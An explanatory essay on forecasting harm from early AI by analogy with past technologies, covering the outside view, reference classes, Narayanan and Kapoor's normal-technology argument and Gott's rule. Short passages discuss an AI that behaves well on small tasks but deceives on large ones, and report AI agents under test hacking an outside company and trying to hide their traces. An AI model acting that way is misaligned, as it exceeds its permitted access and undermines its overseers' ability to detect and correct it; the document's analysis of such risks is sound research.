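# Predicting the harm early AI systems can do from the record of past technologies

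## What a reference class is and how it is used to predict harm

Predicting the harm of artificial intelligence from the record of past technologies is a kind of reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Insurers, for example, price a young driver's policy using the accident record of other young drivers. To predict the harm from AI, a forecaster looks at the harm done by earlier inventions, earlier weapons, or some other comparable set, and expects something similar.

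The forecasts concern only early AI systems, meaning today's systems and their near successors, before any that outperform people at nearly everything. An argument that works for chatbots and coding assistants may well fail for superhuman AI.

### The outside view and the inside view

The method grew out of research on why plans go wrong. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is sparse and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky later introduced the terms still used for the two approaches, the inside view for predicting from the details of the case and the outside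 view for predicting from the record of similar cases.

*Beware the 'inside view'* illustrates the difference with a textbook on decision making that Kahneman and a team were writing for Israeli high schools in the 1970s. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Yet Fox's own guess a few minutes earlier had been in line with everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

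Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. A more general reason to take that view is that a plan finishes on time only if many things all go right. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With twenty independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. People do not do this calculation in their heads, and when they add a safety margin, they stay too close to their first estimate. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) likewise traced over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. The completion times of past projects already include the delays caused by strikes and illnesses,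 and by mishaps that no planner would have thought to list.

This explains why planners are too optimistic, but it doesn't show that people who imagine AI disasters are too pessimistic. A detailed story of catastrophe comes true only if every step in it happens, and people who forget that will overrate its likelihood. But the chance of harm by any route is more like the chance that a building is finished late, which people underestimate.

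Kahneman and Tversky did have a broader reason to distrust striking forecasts in either direction, which is that people make predictions as extreme as their impressions even when impressions are a poor guide. Their remedy was to pull the intuitive estimate back towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this type and their outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If ρ were zero, he should predict 4,000 for every manuscript, and he should leave his own estimate uncorrected only if ρ were 1.

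Kahneman and Tversky granted that a forecaster who follows this rule will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly flagging many ordinary cases, which is not worth it in most situations. That seems right for a publisher, but less clearly right for disasters, where one miss may do far more harm than many false alarms. The regressed figure can still be the best single guess about a disaster but a poor guide to what to prepare for. Kahneman and Tversky also presented their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

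### From past projects to a number

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the idea became an official method for estimating the cost of transport projects, which the UK Department for Transport adopted in 2004. Rail projects had overrun their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%, and the forecasts had not improved over 70 years of data. Random errors would have averaged close to zero, so Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who developed the British figures with the consultancy Cowi, blames a mixture of optimism and deliberate underestimating by promoters who compete for funds. Past outcomes are a check on both because they show what projects actually cost.

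The routine has three steps. The forecaster first collects completed projects of the same kind, enough of them to support statistics and similar enough to the new project for the comparison to be fair. The second step is to find the spread of outcomes: sort the overruns from smallest to largest and read off what share of projects stayed below each level. Finally the forecaster raises the new estimate by the overrun that matches the certainty the funder wants. If F(u) is the share of past projects that overran by no more than u, a funder who wants a probability p of staying within budget sets

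budget = base estimate × (1 + u), where F(u) = p

The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was for Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2, in October 2004. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million (25%) for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed this estimate for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, using uplifts from a class of 46 comparable rail projects. Arup added 40% to the base cost for an even chance of staying within budget, which gave £357 million, and 57% for an 80% chance, which gave £400 million. Judging by those projects, the promoters' £320 million was more likely than not to be too low. Arup suspected that its own figures were also low, because the uplifts were meant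 for projects at the point of decision to build, and Line 2 was at an earlier and riskier stage.

Later planners in Edinburgh went back to the inside view. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the estimated cost of the first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, was £498 million in the final business case. The estimate had a 12% risk allowance, which was supposed to give 90% confidence, but no uplift for optimism. Trams began running in May 2014, three years late, and the project cost £776 million. The scheme had changed too much by then to test Arup's figures, and a single project could not show whether a probability was right anyway.

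The reference class played only a small part in the tram forecast. Engineers had already estimated the tram's cost, and Arup used the 46 projects only to find the factor by which such estimates tend to fall short. A forecaster of AI harm usually has no comparable estimate to correct and must take the whole number from the reference class, so any mistake in choosing the class directly affects the forecast.

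### Which class?

The chance that an aircraft will crash on its next flight can be estimated from the crash rate among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those the same company has flown in the last ten years. In an invented example, the rate is one crash per five million flights for all aircraft and one per million for the make, and the company has flown 100,000 flights without a crash. All three records are accurate, but they give different predictions, and the company's own record gives a risk of zero, which nobody should believe. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which one to use. The logician John Venn described the problem in 1876, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

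A forecaster can define the class by the features that affect the outcome, such as the age of an aircraft's engines, and ignore the rest, such as the colour of its seats. But it takes a large record of crashes to find out which features matter, and each added feature shrinks the class, until it holds only the one aircraft, which has never crashed. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off in choosing a class for a new book. Hardcover novels in general are plentiful but too varied, while other books by the same author are similar but so few that the new one could easily fall outside their range. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise, which is a sensible judgement, but there is no formula for making it.

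Where records are plentiful, statistics can help in choosing a reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, studied 274 hydro-electric dams for an inquiry into a Canadian one. Canadian dams had overrun their budgets by 41% on average and dams elsewhere by 99%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they kept all the dams in one class. That is defensible, although with only 19 Canadian dams the test could easily have missed a real difference. The choice of class matters much more across energy projects, where the average overrun was 1% for solar power and 122% for nuclear. Someone estimating the overrun for a wholly new kind of power plant could get almost any figure between these, depending on which existing plants they decide it resembles. A forecaster of AI harm is in much the same position.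 Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class becomes harder with new and unfamiliar technologies.

When past cases are hard to compare, a forecaster can sometimes solve the problem by measuring a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the development costs of very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are not, because unrealistic planning is common to them all. The choice of quantity also matters for harm, which can be measured in deaths, deaths per user or money lost. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged that some problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record, and gave the example of a 1970s forecast of demand for nuclear energy in 2000.

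In a good reference class, the past cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that the forecaster could swap them without changing any expectation about them. If X₁ to Xₙ are the outcomes of the past cases and Xₙ₊₁ is the outcome of the new one, they are exchangeable when the joint probability of any list of outcomes stays the same however the cases are reordered. Whether this holds depends on what the forecaster knows. A passenger who knows only the manufacturer may treat every aircraft of that make as interchangeable, but a mechanic who has just found a crack in one aircraft's wing cannot treat that aircraft like the others. Exchangeability would justify the typicality assumption, which treats a case as if it were a random draw from the chosen class.

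A new case can exceed every past case even if it is exchangeable with them. If n + 1 cases are exchangeable and no two tie, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new case has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all the earlier ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had cost figures for 269 of their dams, so a further dam, exchangeable with those, would have a 1 in 270 chance of setting a new record. Exchangeability alone does not determine how far the new dam would exceed the old record.

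### Three meanings of typical harm

Two forecasters who agree on the reference class can still disagree about which statistic to use. The median dam, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier call the typical project, overran its budget by 32%, but the mean overrun was 96%. The worst overrun, 5,142% at the Višegrad dam project of 1980 to 1995, makes up about a fifth of the sum of all the percentage overruns. Without it, the mean falls to roughly 77%, while the median barely changes.

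The "typical harm" of a technology is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the damage done by the median technology, which is probably something as harmless as the stapler. It can also mean the worst single event that any technology has caused, or the total damage from all technologies, which one can divide by their number to get an average. The median is a reasonable guide to how the next invention will probably turn out, but a bad guide to how much damage a society should plan for, which depends on the total. The worst event so far bears on how bad things can get. The three figures differ widely when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the damage.

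### The argument from past technologies

With these terms in place, the case for expecting little harm from early AI systems is short:

1. Past technologies did limited damage.
2. Early AI systems are a member of the class of past technologies.
3. So one should expect limited damage from early AI systems.

Both premises are ambiguous. "Limited" in the first can refer to the median harm, the worst event or the total, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The second is trivially true if it means only that AI is a technology, just as the aircraft with the cracked wing is still an aircraft. To support the conclusion, it has to mean that AI is exchangeable with the rest of the class with respect to harm, which is a much stronger claim. The conclusion is an expectation, and whatever its value, it is compatible with some chance of a very large loss.

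Critics raise four objections to the argument. Some dispute the choice of class, since the record would look much worse if AI were grouped with weapons or pandemics instead of with inventions in general. Others argue that rare, large events may cause most of the damage and that a short record can easily miss them. A third objection is survival bias. A disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so the past may look safer than it was. Finally, some hold that AI has capabilities no earlier technology had, so it is not exchangeable with anything in the record.

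## The case that early AI will do the damage past technologies did

The most developed case for expecting familiar kinds of damage from AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as a new species that will escape human control unless governments take drastic steps.

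The forecast covers early AI systems and some later ones. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's but without superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

They base the forecast on historical patterns in how inventions spread and how societies regulate them, not on the average harm that past technologies did. They assume that those patterns will hold for AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is still a typicality assumption, but it concerns the process rather than the number of victims. That makes it harder to turn into an estimate of damage but easier to defend, because two technologies can spread at a similar pace even if they harm people in completely different ways.

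### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects into three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Diffusion is the adoption of those products by people and firms. Most of the benefit and harm comes during diffusion, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little until products based on it are built and widely adopted.

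The argument depends least on the limit on invention. Researchers can slow invention by crowding into popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. A shortage of computing power can also slow it. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because products and habits would still lag behind.

AI applications develop slowly where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which is then used to improve the software. That loop took more than two decades, because a company cannot let its cars crash a million times to learn from the crashes. Applications also develop slowly because much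 of what workers know is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm.

How fast a technology spreads depends on people changing how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to have a visible effect on productivity, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers. AI seemed to spread faster at first, and by August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. But it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, so people used it lightly in its first two years. These figures don't show how fast that use would grow.

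Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who might reoffend or mistreat a child. Most used simple methods that were decades old. An exception was a more complex system that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and a warning based on that comes too late to help the doctor. Some hospitals nonetheless adopted the system quickly, and its failures show why they should adopt such tools slowly.

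### Time to respond

Slow diffusion can limit harm because institutions usually learn from damage. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic halts to trading. If a technology spreads slowly, the early accidents happen while few people are exposed to it, and regulators can make rules before it reaches most of the people it could harm.

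A toy calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the number of users grows by g every year, each user causes an amount of harm h a year, and effective rules arrive after T years. Then

damage before the rules = h × g × T² / 2

Halving the speed of diffusion halves this damage, and halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. The formula works only if harm grows with the number of users, so it fails for a technology that lets a single user do enormous damage.

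For slow diffusion to protect people, someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this went badly with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected users, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will be more like cars and others more like social media, so even on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, slow diffusion protects people from only some of the harm.

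### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave the main responsibility for accidents with the companies that build and deploy AI, and have regulators step in where the market gives too little incentive for safety. They acknowledge that one company could become too big for this to work. If a single agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) controlled nearly every consumer device, a fault in it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm. They would prevent that by keeping control of AI spread among many firms.

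Arms races in which competitors cut corners on safety to keep up with each other are an old problem, and regulation has ended them before. American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation all went through one. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a company was, so companies could save money by putting them at risk, until regulators made companies bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and then its funding. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason, although a handful of companies is too small a sample to establish that.

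Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, when they discuss accidents. The harm from a nuclear power plant falls mostly on the country that builds it, so governments had no reason to race each other towards unsafe plants, and in many countries the public turned against nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it excludes military use, the setting in which past technologies killed the most people.

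On misuse, they argue that developers cannot make a model safe by training it to refuse. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm lies in what the sender does with the email. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and checks on who buys dangerous biological materials. They add that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

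A misaligned system acts against the intentions of its developer or user without anyone wishing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misalignment the most speculative of the risks, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement would show that its risk is zero.

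Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at lesser work. An organisation will not put a robot in charge of a factory if it steals paperclips when told to fetch some quickly. That robot is easy to catch because it fails on its first errand, but a system that behaved well in small tasks and badly in large ones would pass the same test. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and by using other AI to detect it. The history of past technologies such as steamboats has little bearing on whether those methods work well enough, which is a technical question.

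### A median without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. They argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of AI catastrophe, partly because it has no useful reference class. They had taken the same position in an earlier essay on extinction probabilities. So they use past technologies to predict how AI will spread, but deny that those technologies can be used to estimate the chance of a disaster.

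These positions are consistent, but together they limit what anyone can conclude from the essay. Suppose that of 100 equally likely futures, 95 bring one unit of harm and five bring 1,000 units. The median harm is 1 and the mean is about 51. The five worst futures account for 98% of the expected harm, and even a perfect forecast of the median would leave them out. Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor predict may therefore still think that most of the danger comes from unlikely futures.

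Their policy proposals do allow for this. They recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures would be worth having in a bad future as well as the median one.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that normal does not mean predictable. Chatbots had harmed some users psychologically in ways that surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected had not happened. They said no one could know the social effects of AI over the following three to five years, even if its capabilities stopped improving. This weakens any attempt to predict the kind of harm from the record of past technologies, but not the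 argument about speed.

The AI as Normal Technology team still expects gradual change, with year-on-year growth like that from earlier innovations. It takes this position in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk piece written jointly with the team behind a forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI too different from past technologies for their argument about danger to hold. They say the two arguments are separate. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect slow effects on employment, but it does not protect against misuse. The toy formula fails for misuse because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation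 to adopt anything.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their answer on misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered without restricting access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, improved operating systems, tested software automatically and repaired it faster. The two accept that attackers briefly had the advantage, that AI might give it back to them, and that hospitals, schools and power grids would then be at real risk. The precedent shows that a society can recover from cyberattacks, but it offers much less reassurance about attacks that kill people before anyone has adapted.

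In a Persuasion interview from the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many things have to go right before AI becomes useful across the economy. A successful attack may need far fewer, so the obstacles that slow the benefits needn't slow the harm as much.

The most important revision came in September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had hacked an outside company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a system, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. A year earlier they had argued that the risks of AI arise at deployment. If a system can do damage before its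 release, slow diffusion cannot limit that damage, and institutions lose some of the time to adapt that the argument depends on.

They maintain that the incidents also supported their view. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned of their behaviour and reacted fiercely while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This fits the pattern in which small failures give warning of larger ones. But they had just conceded that they had trusted the companies too much, and the warning will help only if the companies change what they do.

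They now also say when the framework might fail. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation partly to measure progress towards that point. They expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought the speed of human and organisational change would set the pace for society. They called resilience the most neglected defence, which suggests they do not expect institutions to use the extra time well by default.

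### The early record of six technologies

The argument depends on how much damage industries did before there were effective rules. The original essay names industries but doesn't give their casualties, so the table below uses commonly cited round figures. Several of the death tolls are disputed, and the date when rules became effective is a matter of judgement.

| Technology | Early damage | Worst single event | Time before effective rules |
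|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | More than 2,000 deaths from boiler explosions in the US by 1848 | *Sultana*, 1865: more than 1,100 dead | About 40 years, from the first boats on western US rivers (1811) to the inspection law of 1852 |
| Cars | About 4,000 deaths a year in the US by 1913 and 50,000 by 1966 | Small beside the yearly toll: the Le Mans racing crash of 1955 killed more than 80 | About 70 years, to the US vehicle safety law of 1966 |
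| Aviation | Frequent fatal crashes, which killed more than 30 US airmail pilots between 1918 and 1927 | Tenerife runway collision, 1977: 583 dead | 23 years, from the first powered flight (1903) to the US law of 1926 |
| Nuclear power | Few deaths in the first decades | Chernobyl, 1986: about 30 deaths within months, and perhaps thousands from later cancers | None in the US, where the law that opened the industry in 1954 also required licences |
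| Thalidomide | About 10,000 children born with malformations | No single event | About 4 years, from sale in West Germany (1957) to withdrawal (1961) |
| Leaded petrol | Several refinery workers dead in 1924, then lead exposure across whole populations | No single event | About 50 years, from first sale (1923) to US limits in the 1970s |

The table covers technologies remembered for their harm, so it cannot show how harmful a typical invention is. The delay before effective rules ranged from zero to about 70 years. It was short for thalidomide, whose victims had rare and striking injuries that doctors could trace to one drug. It was longer for leaded petrol, whose harm, like that of social media, was spread thinly over millions of people and hard to see in any one of them.

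In three of the rows, the worst event came after the rules were introduced. The *Sultana* exploded 13 years after the inspection law, and the Tenerife collision happened half a century after American aviation got a regulator. Rules can make each journey safer while vehicles grow and carry more people, so the worst possible accident can get worse even as the average risk falls. The history of regulation is therefore a reason to expect rates of harm to fall, but it doesn't guarantee that the largest disaster will happen early or stay small.

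The table also leaves out most deliberate harm. Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with four aircraft on 11 September 2001, about five times as many as died at Tenerife, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. Aviation's accident record is therefore the wrong basis for predicting the damage from AI if the prediction includes misuse.

### Normal technologies that did lasting harm

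Even someone who agrees that AI is a normal technology can find the record of past technologies alarming. Farming and industrialisation were probably the two largest technological changes in history, and both were bad for many of the people who lived through them.

Farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering, but in many regions the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of earlier foragers and show worse teeth and more disease. The food surplus also supported rulers and larger wars. Factories later made goods cheap, but the workers who filled Britain's industrial towns lived with crowding, smoke and infectious disease, and historians still argue about how soon higher wages made up for it. Both changes left later generations better off, but that didn't help the people who had been harmed, and the bad period after farming began may have lasted thousands of years.

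New technologies may do harm at first because powerful people are best placed to profit from new ways to produce and coordinate. Early writing helped palaces and temples keep accounts and collect taxes long before most people could read. But vaccines and sanitation helped ordinary people almost at once, so a great change need not begin with harm. AI could follow either pattern, depending on whether people first use it mainly to manage and replace workers or to treat the sick.

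The historical evidence has weaknesses. Cities were unhealthy long before there were factories, and children worked on farms before they worked in mills, so some of the misery that people blame on industry was due to poverty. Electricity and the telephone spread with much less harm to their first users. Farming and industrialisation are also only two cases, and a critic may have picked them because they fit. Their bad periods differed in length by a factor of perhaps a hundred, so nobody can use them to predict how long a bad period for AI would last.

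Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. They cite the harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. They say that if AI is a normal technology, then large job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline become far more important than the catastrophes that worry others. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about how much damage a normal technology can do.

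How harmful past technologies look depends on what one counts. If each technology counts once, most did little harm. If one counts events, the worst were terrible but limited. The deadliest accident in the table killed somewhat more than a thousand people, or perhaps a few thousand if Chernobyl's later cancers are included. If one counts the people harmed, leaded petrol did much more damage than the *Sultana*, though it caused no famous disaster, and the first centuries of farming and the growth of the industrial towns each did more still.

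Giving every technology equal weight is hard to justify for AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, not with minor inventions. The relevant class is the few technologies that reorganised whole economies, and several of those did wide and lasting harm before most people were better off. Early AI systems could do the same and still be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But the harm from those earlier technologies built up over decades or centuries, so they are poor evidence, in either direction, about the chance of a sudden disaster that kills millions.

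## Predicting from the assumption that our time is typical

Another argument against expecting an AI disaster soon treats our own time, or ourselves, as a random draw from human history, and a randomly chosen time is unlikely to be unusually important. This argument doesn't use the record of past technologies. It assumes that our time or we ourselves are typical, rather than that AI is a typical technology, so someone can accept it and still think that AI is unlike every earlier invention.

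### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer applies to time the cosmological idea that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. He takes the human species to be about 250,000 years old and assumes it will last another 50,000, which he considers conservative. A lifetime of 100 years is 0.033% of that total (he mistakenly gives 0.33%). He concludes that it is unwise to assume the most important period of history falls within one's own lifetime, especially since people tend to overrate their own time. He accepts that a particular time could be special, but wants extraordinary evidence for it.

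DeBoer is arguing with people who expect AI to transform civilisation, so his argument concerns superhuman AI or something close to it. Early AI systems could do enormous damage without making this the most important period in history, since ordinary centuries have had plagues and wars. The influenza of 1918, for example, killed tens of millions of people, and hardly anyone thinks of it as the turning point of human history.

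The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer criticises by name, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He accepts the calculation for events such as asteroid strikes, which are as likely in one century as in another. But he points out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He argues that it is no coincidence this happened within deBoer's lifetime, because nuclear war was impossible for almost all of human history.

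Alexander therefore asks what the event's probability is proportional to. For the birth of a great playwright, the forecaster should count people, and about 7% of everyone ever born is alive now. A dangerous invention is more likely when people are inventing a lot. Nobody has a good count of inventions, so Alexander uses economic growth as a proxy. The world economy has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year.

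| What the forecaster counts | Share that falls in one present-day lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years, with 50,000 still to come | 0.033% |
| People born so far | about 7% |
| Years of life lived by those people | about 18% |
| Proportional growth of the world economy so far | about 20% |
| Growth of the world economy so far, in dollars | about 66% |

The row for years of life is a rough calculation that assumes an average lifespan of 75 years for people alive today and 25 for everyone before them. The two rows for the economy are Alexander's. His 20% looks too high, because a tripling is a fifth of all proportional growth only if the economy has grown 243-fold (3⁵) in total. It has grown tens of thousands of times since there were only a few million foragers living at subsistence, so the share is nearer 10%.

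The 7% figure covers only people born so far, while DeBoer's count includes future people. If humanity lasts another 50,000 years with 130 million births a year, today's population will be about 0.12% of everyone who ever lived.

The assumption can therefore give any answer from 0.03% to 66% without using any facts about AI. This is the reference class problem again, applied to moments instead of technologies. Alexander is right that technical progress is a better unit than calendar years for a disaster that requires computers. But a forecaster who chooses it for that reason is already relying on a view of what causes AI disasters, and the forecast then depends little on the assumption that our time is typical.

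From these shares and a similar calculation with productivity, Alexander puts the chance that the most exciting advance so far falls in deBoer's lifetime at about 15%. Revolutions as large as farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles this to about 30% for another one in a lifetime. He suggests perhaps 7% for an apocalypse but is unsure how to calculate it. He thinks people should drop these figures once they have more direct evidence. In his example, the prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should no longer use that number.

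### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the idea that our moment is not special into a formula, which he published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains the derivation. Suppose something has lasted t years so far and will last another f. If we happen to observe it at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed, t/(t + f), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is then a 95% chance that the fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at 39/40 it is 1/39 as long. So, with 95% confidence,

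t/39 < f < 39t

If something has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least f more years is t/(t + f), so it has an even chance of lasting at least another t years.

Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, which gives it between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He noted that the record of other mammals gives a similar range, 50,000 to 7.4 million years. But the result depends on the unit here too. About 110 billion people have been born. If each of us is at a random place in the order of births, between 2.8 billion and 4.3 trillion births are still to come, which would take between 22 and 33,000 years at 130 million a year. Counting births instead of years therefore lowers the bottom of the range from about 5,100 years to 22.

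For AI, one can count from 2012, when a neural network with many layers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning, the training of such networks, took off. Suppose, purely for illustration, that no AI disaster caused mass casualties in the 14 years from then to 2026. By Gott's rule, the period without such a disaster will last between 14/39 = 0.36 and 14 × 39 = 546 more years.

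Landsberg, Dewynne and Please got the same interval in 1993 when they applied the rule to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. The government lost office 3.6 years later, and Gott counts this as a success for the formula. The interval was so wide that the formula would also have succeeded if the Conservatives had lost office after six months or in the year 2500.

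The top of the interval is always 39² = 1,521 times the bottom. Early AI systems will be with us only until something much more capable replaces them, so a forecast of their harm has to distinguish between the next few years and the next few decades. An interval from four months to five centuries is too wide for this, because it includes nearly every date anyone cares about.

The formula does give a probability for shorter periods, but that depends on where one starts the clock:

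| Start of the quiet run | Length by 2026 | 95% interval for the years left | Chance that it ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that established AI as a field | 70 years | 1.8 to 2,730 | 7% |
| 2012, the rise of deep learning | 14 years | 0.36 to 546 | 26% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 years | 0.1 to 156 | 56% |

All three starting points are reasonable, but they give chances for the same five years that vary by a factor of eight. Each figure is the chance that the run ends, which would also happen if people gave up deep learning for some other method, so it isn't quite the chance of a disaster. The rule also doesn't estimate how many people a disaster would kill.

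### What changes once the age is known

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) accepts that Gott's rule is true of something whose age nobody has looked up, but calls it trivial. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but this does not mean that a 60-year-old spectator has an even chance of reaching 120, or that a month-old baby has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game.

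Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. If S(t) is the share of them that last at least t years, then

chance of lasting at least f more years = S(t + f) / S(t)

This agrees with Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, meaning that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Caves thinks this assumption is the best available guess when one cannot identify any time scale, such as a human lifespan, and a bad guess otherwise.

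Caves tried to settle the dispute over Gott's rule with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each of those six an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

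Gott has a good record on groups that he chose without regard to age. He applied the 95% interval to all 313 heads of state and government in office on the day his 1993 paper came out. Ten years later, it had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one still undecided. Caves would also expect this result, so it doesn't settle whether to use the rule for AI, a single case about which we know more than its age.

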